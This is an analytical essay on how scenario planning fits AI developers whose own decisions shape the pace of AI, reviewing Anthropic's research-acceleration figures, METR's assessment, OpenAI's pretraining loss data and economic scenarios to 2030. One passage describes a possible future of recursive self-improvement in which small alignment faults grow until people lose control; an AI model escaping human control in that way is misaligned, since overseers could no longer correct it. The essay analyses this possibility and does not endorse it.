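# Strategic planning by AI developers whose own decisions shape the future they plan for

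## Scenario planning and the assumption of an outside world

Scenario planning is a method for making long-term decisions when nobody can predict future conditions. Planners write a few contrasting descriptions of the future, called scenarios, and examine how a plan would fare in each. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, trace the method to the French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation (an American research institute) in the 1950s. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s.

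The scenarios nearly always describe conditions outside the organisation, such as prices, laws, technologies and customers' habits, and the organisation then works out its response. This approach is poorly suited to frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI whose AI models are among the most capable yet built. They are uncertain about how quickly AI will advance, what their rivals will do and how governments will react, and their own decisions affect all three.

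### How the method works

In the procedure that Peter Schwartz set out in *The Art of the Long View*, as summarised by Mind Tools, planners first name the decision that managers face. They list the facts that would make it succeed or fail, such as facts about customers and competitors, and then the driving forces, the larger trends that shape those facts.

In FoAM's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach*, a practitioners' guide, planners use the forces that are both very important and very uncertain as the axes of their scenarios. Two axes with two extremes each give four futures. Planners use few axes because each added axis multiplies the number of scenarios. Convergence Analysis, an AI research organisation, cites a study by Kilian and colleagues that lists 14 uncertain features of AI's future, with 47 possible values in total, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios.

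Planners then turn each chosen combination into a story of how the world gets there from the present, and test their strategies against these stories. In *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process*, the planning theorist Kees van der Heijden compares this to testing a model aircraft in a wind tunnel, with the strategy as the model and the scenarios as the test conditions. His example is a multinational company deciding in the early 1990s whether to leave South Africa, carry on as it was, invest for the short term or invest for the long term. He puts these four strategies in the rows of a table and four political futures for the country in the columns. In one future, an unrepresentative government stays in power. In another, conditions slowly improve as diverse groups learn to work together. Managers judge every strategy in every future before they compare the strategies.

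A strategy that performs acceptably in every scenario is robust. It protects against losses but usually earns only modest returns. Managers may instead keep their options open for as long as possible, or fund several strategies at once until the future becomes clearer. They may also gamble on one scenario, which van der Heijden would consider only if the worst case does not threaten the organisation's survival.

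Planners in this tradition usually don't assign probabilities to their scenarios. Van der Heijden argues that nobody, however expert, can justify a probability for a unique event, so an average weighted by such probabilities is meaningless. Convergence Analysis is less strict, arguing that few strategies work in every scenario, and that a planner whose best strategy works in only some of them has to decide whether those are the likelier ones. That seems right, at least when no robust strategy is available, because the planner then has to act on some view of the odds, even if they never write it down.

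### Shell and the oil shock

The best-known use of the method is Pierre Wack's at Shell, where he directed the planning department's business environment division from 1971 to 1981. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) begins with a planning system that Shell introduced in 1965, which looked six years ahead and worked well as long as the future resembled the past. Longer-range studies then suggested that it would not. Demand was growing so fast that the oil market would soon have almost no spare capacity, and producing countries in the Middle East would have good reasons to limit their output.

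In an early trial, planners at Shell's French subsidiary built four scenarios from two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether France would liberalise its oil market. The scenarios were tidy but did not help managers make decisions, and neither did Shell's first company-wide set. Wack concluded that combining obvious uncertainties was only a first step, and that planners had to find out which outcomes were already settled.

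He called these settled matters predetermined elements, meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people downstream can expect a flood within days. The team looked for equivalents in the oil market by studying each producing country's interests. Iran's reserves would shrink relative to its production under every scenario, so the team could expect Iran to seek higher prices rather than higher output. Saudi Arabia had ample oil but would earn more from it than its government could usefully spend. No country had both very large reserves and enough use for the money to want to pump them quickly.

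In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. One family included a disruption of oil supply in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. In the other, there was somehow enough energy. The planners built this second family largely to show managers what would have to happen for their existing optimism to be justified. One of these scenarios, the "three-miracles" scenario, required huge discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to exhaust their reserves for the benefit of consumers, and no war or accident that would call for spare capacity.

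Managers found this persuasive, but Wack estimates that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it. So in the 1973 scenarios, written before that October's oil embargo, his team treated the disruption as certain and left open only its timing and severity. They compared the company to a canoeist who hears rapids around the bend. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early.

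This is the inventor's own account of a success, written twelve years later. The 1972 scenarios placed the disruption about two years later than it happened. A 2013 article in Harvard Business Review credits the planners with envisioning the decade's crises "to some extent".

After the 1972 presentation, Shell decided to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries, and its planners described the likely effects on inflation and the balance of payments. If those governments had cut oil use in time, Shell would have helped prevent the future it was preparing for. But the planners concluded from the talks that governments would react only after the event, which helped them rule out the more hopeful scenarios. Wack adds that Shell had not yet learned how to change how governments saw the world.

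### Contextual and transactional environments

The theory behind this outward view is older than Shell's scenarios. In *The Causal Texture of Organizational Environments*, Emery and Trist (1965) sorted the connections that matter to an organisation into links inside it (L11), exchanges from the organisation to its environment (L12) and from the environment to the organisation (L21), and links between parts of the environment itself (L22). They argued that existing theory, which treated organisations as open systems, could handle the exchanges but left out L22, which they called the causal texture of the environment.

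"The Causal Texture of Organizational Environments" describes a British canning company with about 65 percent of the market for a canned vegetable. The company spent several million pounds on an automated factory that could make little else. During construction, the last post-war controls on steel strip and tin ended, which made cans cheap for small firms. The spread of frozen food left surplus crops that these firms could buy cheaply, and the new supermarkets wanted cheap goods to sell under their own names. Within three years the small canners had more than half the market. The company had caused none of these changes, and its managers did not see them combining until it was too late.

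*Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy* (Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues, 2017) bases its version of scenario planning on the distinction between an organisation's transactional and contextual environments. The transactional environment consists of the parties the organisation deals with and can influence, such as customers, suppliers, competitors and partners. The contextual environment consists of everything beyond its influence. The paper's examples of contextual change include macroeconomic conditions and technology. Scenarios explore how the contextual environment might transform the transactional one.

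Economists call a variable exogenous if forces outside the planner's influence set it, and endogenous if the planner's own decisions partly set it. Scenario planners treat the contextual environment as exogenous, and their practice reinforces this focus on outside forces. When the Finnish food company Fazer began its scenario work, managers asked what would happen if sales volumes or margins collapsed. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues report in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight* that these questions proved too self-focused. The company learned more by turning to matters such as the effect of climate change on its crops.

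Treating the outside world as independent of the firm's own decisions is a sound simplification for most firms and most variables. If an oil producer that supplies 2 percent of the world's oil cuts its output by a tenth, world supply falls by 0.2 percent. Even if each 1 percent of lost supply raised the price by 10 percent, the price would rise by only 2 percent, and other producers could offset much of that by pumping more. The firm loses little accuracy by treating the price as given.

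Shell was large enough to have some influence on the price of oil, but the price still depended mainly on producing governments, total demand and spare capacity. In 1981, after war broke out between Iran and Iraq, other oil companies stockpiled oil while Shell sold its excess. Prices then collapsed. Shell's sales can only have added to the glut, but the decision paid off because Shell's effect on the price was small compared with everyone else's.

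The boundary is still a matter of degree. Rolls-Royce, which Ramírez and colleagues advised, had half the market for engines on wide-body airliners. Its planners asked how future technologies would change the market for power systems, but the answer must depend partly on what Rolls-Royce chooses to develop. Emery and Trist had also allowed for organisations so large that their actions set off new processes in the environment, like soldiers marching in step over a bridge. They named competition through research and development as another source of these processes. In these conditions an organisation can influence its environment but not control it, because the effects of its actions may fade away or grow far beyond what anyone expected.

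### Where a frontier developer's choices enter

AI developers train a large model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next small piece of text or code across an enormous collection of both. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text or code after this stage, so lower is better. Researchers usually calculate the loss on each piece and average it over many pieces. If the model gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight, the loss on that piece is ln 8, or about 2.08. At one in four, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39.

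In reinforcement learning, usually a later stage of training, the model attempts tasks, receives scores, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own successors.

For most organisations, AI progress belongs to the contextual environment, meaning the conditions that their own decisions barely affect. Ramirez and colleagues describe a scenario exercise that Unum Limited, a British insurer, ran in 2025. One of its two main uncertainties was whether AI would mostly displace jobs or create skilled ones. Unum's decisions about its insurance policies will not noticeably change how capable AI becomes.

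A frontier developer could list the same uncertainty, but it also decides how much compute to buy, which research to pursue and when to release a model. It helps set several of the features in Kilian's study, including the duration of the transition to advanced AI, the intensity of competition, and how far AI companies coordinate on safety standards. Convergence Analysis points out that one actor may be able to change a feature of the world that is fixed for another.

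The developer's influence runs in a loop, which an invented example makes easier to follow:

1. Belief about the future. Managers conclude that within two years AI systems will be able to run a research programme without human help.
2. Plan. They decide that the company must have such a system before its rivals do.
3. Action or publication. The company orders more chips, moves researchers to the project and perhaps publishes its forecast.
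4. Changed future. Rivals, investors and governments respond to what they see, and such systems arrive sooner or later than they otherwise would have.

Managers then look at the changed world and revise their beliefs, and the loop begins again. If the systems arrive within two years, the original forecast will look accurate, though it may be accurate partly because the company acted on it. Conversely, a warning will look mistaken if governments or developers heed it and prevent the harm.

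The loop also complicates the comparison of strategies. When the multinational in South Africa compared leaving with staying, it could treat the country's four political futures as unaffected by its choice, since one company's departure was unlikely to decide who governed, though the departure of every foreign company at once might have. A frontier developer comparing rapid expansion with restraint can't rely on the same assumption. Rapid expansion may make a future of intense competition more likely, so a strategy that performs well in that future may also have helped to bring it about. Some planning methods let the probability of each future depend on the strategy chosen, but the standard scenario exercise does not.

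In *How Ghost Scenarios Haunt Strategy Execution*, Lang and Ramírez (2024) compare a company's strategy to the figure in a picture and its context to the background. People can concentrate on either one but not both at once, so Lang and Ramírez advise executives to switch between them. This advice works well for an insurer thinking about AI. An AI developer that follows it will find that the context includes some of its own decisions, and will have to estimate how much difference they make. If they make very little, the developer can plan much as Shell did.

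## How much of the pace of AI a developer's own decisions set

A single developer can change how fast the whole field moves in at least four ways:

- It uses its AI systems to speed up its own research, so its next model arrives sooner.
- Its ideas spread to rivals through papers, departing staff and products that show a method works.
- Its releases prompt other companies to release sooner or spend more.
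- Its demand for capital and chips draws money into AI and encourages suppliers to expand, though it may also leave fewer chips for everyone else.

The most detailed measurements are of how much AI helps with a developer's own research. Anthropic has published figures on this, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has compared the company's claims with Anthropic's internal records. The evidence on ideas, releases and chips is more indirect.

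A company's revenue growth is fairly easy to measure, but it overstates what the company adds to the field. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the growth in frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. More revenue pays for more compute, which helps to build the next model. But if Anthropic had grown more slowly, a rival would have won some of its customers and bought some of its chips.

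It is harder to tell whether one company's move prompted another's. After Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement in June 2026, OpenAI wrote that it also saw early signs of this in its systems, and the Japanese research organisation Sakana AI launched a laboratory devoted to the subject. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, treats both moves as attempts to take advantage of the subject's sudden prominence. OpenAI and Sakana AI may equally have been working on it for months beforehand.

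### Anthropic's figures on its own research

Anthropic's June essay, *When AI builds itself*, gives several measures of how much its AI model, Claude, contributes to the company's work. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have cited 90 percent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The company considers its 80 percent figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and software automatically generated some of the lines not credited to Claude.

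The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after four years without change. Anthropic cautions that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same test. The model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. Comparing models is more informative, because they all start from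 the same code.

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

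Outside researchers doubted the fourfold figure more strongly. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, considers a gain that large very unlikely. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would be equally well off without AI if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. METR (2026) had similarly criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

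People may also work much faster without producing much more of value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported that AI tools made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Anthropic's essay suggests that this gap arises partly because staff use Claude for jobs nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a human four years, but Anthropic would presumably never have assigned an engineer to it for that long.

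The parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. The same work then takes 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.5625 of the original time, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double their speed. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing much of it.

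Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reached a somewhat higher estimate. He assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025. Under every standard economic model he tried, eight times as much code then implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality seems the weakest part, since many of Anthropic's own staff thought in late 2025 that Claude's code was still worse than human code.

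### Useful tools or a self-improvement loop

Critics accepted most of these numbers but not Anthropic's interpretation of them. In the Scientific American article *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said that AI writing more code shows the technology is helpful rather than "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train". Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public days before the essay appeared, so it had a commercial reason to make its technology look powerful.

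Part of the disagreement is about whether Claude can choose what to work on, as well as do assigned work. To test this, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's. The best model's suggestions were judged better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher did badly. In 127 others, where the researcher's next step was strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 percent of the time.

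In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

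Giansiracusa is right that these figures don't establish a self-improvement loop, in which each generation of AI shortens the time needed to build the next. A company could multiply its output of code without getting a better model any sooner. The stronger test is whether the models are improving faster.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR carried out that test between 12 August and 29 October 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

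METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, mainly using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The comparison included models that Anthropic used internally but never released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that without these models one could argue that there had been a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

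The scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

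Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, whose results a computer can grade. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was less sure about "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

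METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the original, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. With the same share, that figure is about 1.2 times if the overall pace rose to 1.3 times the original, and about 2.1 times if it tripled.

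These numbers are far below what staff reported in informal polls on the company's messaging system, where the average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa explains that a researcher can set up an experiment in an afternoon but still has to wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping.

METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". So people still run the process, as the critics argued in June, but each new model already helps build the next. And a doubling of the pace, if most of it comes from AI, is more than the critics expected from helpful tools.

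nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer, offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores started to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when they also began to rise about twice as fast. Perhaps Anthropic was getting the same one-time benefit a year later. Epoch AI, the research group behind the ECI, also dates a general acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, although it found none on a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

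This fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. A one-time gain from a new training method should leave progress at a steady, higher rate, whereas AI that keeps getting better at research should make the rate keep rising. One year of scores is too little to tell which explanation is right. If nostalgebraist is right, the delay may also mean that an important method passed from one developer to another in about a year, unless Anthropic developed it independently.

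### What Anthropic withheld

Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions would make the assessment harder for outsiders to verify, but defended them for the same reason and because the material had commercial value.

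The redactions are therefore some evidence that ideas spread. Anthropic thinks its rivals would move faster if they knew what it knows, though companies also keep secrets for ordinary commercial reasons. OpenAI faced a similar choice in November, when it published internal measurements of its training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the measurements gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position but that shared safety measures were more urgent. Neither company has quantified how much its rivals would gain.

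METR's work had other limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

Anthropic's published estimates had been lower. In August 2026 it published a report saying that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. According to Mowshowitz, the technical document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 in September estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic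 that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI had tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

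If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct next piece of code used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by about 17 percent a year. The ratio between the two rates is so large partly because the earlier rate was so low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

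Some of the break may come from the measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested, and OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into pieces, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so if the company did not correct for the change, the data could understate its progress before 2026 and exaggerate the later speedup. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so that alone could not cause a break in 2026.

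gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that the break needs no help from AI to explain it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements that its researchers had accumulated and used computing capacity that it had not yet exploited. gw treats this as the explanation that others have to beat, and it does fit the timing well. But it doesn't rule out AI having done some of the recent research.

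Faster progress in pretraining also doesn't mean equally faster progress in what finished models can do. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but two capability indexes did not. On 5 December, METR offered the hypothesis that models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs, which affects their benchmark scores but not their pretraining loss, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

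Unless the break is a measurement error, OpenAI's own actions explain most of it, whether the cause was AI assistance, two years of human research or a decision to train larger models. They may also explain the slow years before the break, if gw is right about the failed attempts to scale up. OpenAI can evidently change the pace of its own pretraining a great deal, but the capability indexes suggest that the effect on what its models can do has been much smaller so far.

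### Better algorithms or more compute

METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, which suggests that much of it came from better methods. Researchers call such improvement algorithmic progress, which means getting more capability from the same amount of computation. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and also thinks that such efficiency gains are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

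In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. Lorica reports that Anthropic warned in its post that developers who accepted a limit on pretraining could use the time to find better ways to train models. This would be a concern only if better methods brought substantial gains, as Anthropic assumes. Researchers still need compute for experiments to find those methods, but a company could make progress by running more experiments without enlarging its largest training run.

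If better methods are the main source of progress, a developer's research choices affect the pace of AI more than the size of its final training run does. Its discoveries may also matter more to other developers, who can all use a method once they know it, whereas only one company can use a given chip at a time. Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

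### The field without the developer

METR compared Anthropic with its own past. A frontier developer deciding how fast to go needs instead to compare the field as it is with the field as it would have been had the developer chosen otherwise. The difference is the developer's counterfactual effect, which could be larger than the acceleration inside the company or much smaller.

If Anthropic had stopped building new models in October 2025, many of its customers and some of its researchers would have moved to OpenAI or Google, and those companies would have used the extra revenue to buy more chips. This would have sped up the rest of the field. But the two companies would also have had one fewer strong competitor to keep up with, one fewer source of new methods, and no newer versions of Claude for their engineers to write code with, all of which would have slowed the field down. None of the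 data from Anthropic or OpenAI shows which effects would have been larger.

The other developers' records don't supply the missing comparison either, because Google and OpenAI have been competing with Anthropic, hiring from the same pool of researchers and learning from its products throughout. Their progress since October 2025 already includes whatever effect Anthropic had on them.

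## How AI developers' published scenarios treat their own decisions

Frontier developers publish essays, economic models and plans that describe where AI may go next. Each depends on drivers such as the pace of progress, the speed of adoption or the risk of disaster. A writer can take a driver as given and work out what follows from it, present it as influenced by the developer's decisions among other causes, or present it as chosen by the developer. The same company may treat the same driver differently in different documents, and sometimes within one.

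### Anthropic's three futures

After the figures on Claude's work in its June 2026 essay, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes three possible futures.

In the first scenario, AI progress slows, and today's systems spread through the economy. Anthropic suggests this could happen if more compute and data don't give AI the judgement of a great researcher, so that progress has to wait for a new idea. It could also happen if chip factories and power grids expand too slowly, or if a sudden shock cuts the supply of chips or electricity. Anthropic would still expect major changes, since Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of one security project. The company includes this scenario "for completeness" but thinks it unlikely, because no capability it can measure has levelled off so far.

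In the second future, AI does most of the work of developing AI, while people still set the direction of research and judge the results. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, although slow steps such as human review would limit the pace. Anthropic thinks the world is probably heading toward this future.

The third future is full recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic considers plausible. The supply of compute and the discovery of more efficient algorithms then set the pace of progress. Anthropic is least certain here about alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The models might solve it themselves, or small faults might grow as each generation builds the next, until people lose control.

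Anthropic introduces the list by stating that what happens next depends on whether the trend continues and on "what we choose to do" if it does. Only the first condition distinguishes the three futures. Using both as axes, as Schwartz's method suggests, would give four combinations, and Anthropic's list omits the one in which the trend could continue but developers hold back. In the three futures, only the AI models in the third might decide to halt development, if they turn out to be wise enough.

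The essay discusses human decisions to slow down only after describing its possible futures. Anthropic writes that the world would benefit from having the option to slow down, but that one company pausing alone would mainly change which company leads. This order makes sense if the futures are meant to show governments what will happen unless somebody acts, but such a forecast still includes Anthropic's own decision not to slow down.

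### The economic scenarios for 2030

Three months later, Anthropic's research institute published a working paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models numerical scenarios for how AI could affect the US economy by 2030. The views in it are the economists' own and not necessarily the company's.

They divide work into tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each task into instances, such as the review of one contract. A scenario consists mainly of assumed paths for four quantities:

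- Reach (*m*) is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, with each task weighted by what employers paid for it before AI.
- Adoption (*d*) is the share of the instances of those tasks that people or companies actually carry out with AI.
- The productivity gain (*a*) is the fall in the cost of each such instance, as a natural logarithm. A gain of 0.45 means that the same resources produce e^0.45, or about 1.57, times as much.
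- The automation share (*ψ*) is the fraction of AI-assisted instances that AI does outright, without a worker.

Further assumptions set how many new tasks for people appear as AI automates old ones, and how easily displaced workers find other jobs.

Reach and adoption follow S-shaped curves that start from estimates for mid-2026, when AI affected 14 percent of tasks and took part in 10 percent of their instances. The productivity gain stays flat or rises in a straight line, and the automation share stays constant. Multiplying reach by adoption gives the share of all the economy's work that involves AI. Multiplying that by the gain, and by labour's 60 percent share of income, gives roughly the rise in total factor productivity, meaning the output that the economy gets from a fixed amount of labour and capital:

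rise in productivity ≈ 0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*

In the substantial scenario, this comes to 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. Gross domestic product (GDP) rises by more than that because AI also makes more capital investment worthwhile.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
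| Productivity gain per instance (log) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive workers' wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
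| Other workers' wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Cognitive workers here are people in management, professional, sales and office jobs, who make up 62 percent of US employees. In the extreme scenario, other workers gain about as much pay in 2030 as cognitive workers lose. Total pay is therefore almost the same as it would have been without AI, so nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital.

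### AI progress as an input

This model includes no AI developers. Korinek and colleagues call the paths exogenous, which they are for most users of the model, but Anthropic helps set them. It extends AI's reach when it releases a more capable AI system, and its prices and products affect adoption.

Even the starting values depend partly on Anthropic's customers. The estimate of reach is based on how much people in each occupation use Claude at work. One guide to the automation share is how often people delegate a whole task to Claude, which they do in about half of conversations on its website and about three quarters of use through other companies' software.

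Korinek and colleagues assume that the technology determines which instances AI automates and that employers take this as given. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the company as having some influence over this. He writes that Anthropic helps customers find ways to do more with their existing staff and looks for ways of working with AI that keep people as active as possible. He also concedes that lasting job losses may be inherent in the technology.

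In the model's substantial scenario, AI takes part in 12 percent of the economy's work and automates three quarters of that, or 9 percent. One new task appears for every four that AI automates, so people lose a net 6.75 percent of the economy's work. If companies designed their products so that AI automated only half of the work it took part in, the net loss would be 4.5 percent, with the same first-order rise in productivity.

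The same equations can show the effect of delay. If AI's reach in the extreme scenario grew one year later than assumed, with adoption and the gain per instance unchanged, AI would affect about 41 percent of tasks at the start of 2030 instead of 50 percent, and the rise in productivity from the formula would be about 0.118 instead of 0.144. A one-month delay would barely change the result, lowering it to about 0.142. So whether Anthropic can reasonably take AI's reach as given depends on how much its own decisions change the pace of the whole field, and the records of its own acceleration are not enough to determine that.

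Recursive self-improvement makes the assumption harder to defend. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* is a web page that presents the scenarios and lets readers enter their own assumptions. According to the page, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. But in the equations, AI speeds up research only by enlarging the economy, which then spends more on research. Even in the extreme scenario, this adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030, and the extra ideas do not extend AI's reach. Self-improvement can therefore enter the model only if someone assumes a steeper curve. Korinek and colleagues say they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation and probably underestimate AI's effect on innovation. More than one outside reviewer made a similar criticism.

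They defend the model by saying they built it to compare assumptions. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not offer them as predictions. Two economists who disagree about unemployment in 2030 can use the model to check whether they differ on what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it or how quickly displaced workers will find jobs. The three cases also cover most of the published range, from estimates of effects that would barely register in national statistics to narratives of explosive growth such as *AI 2027*.

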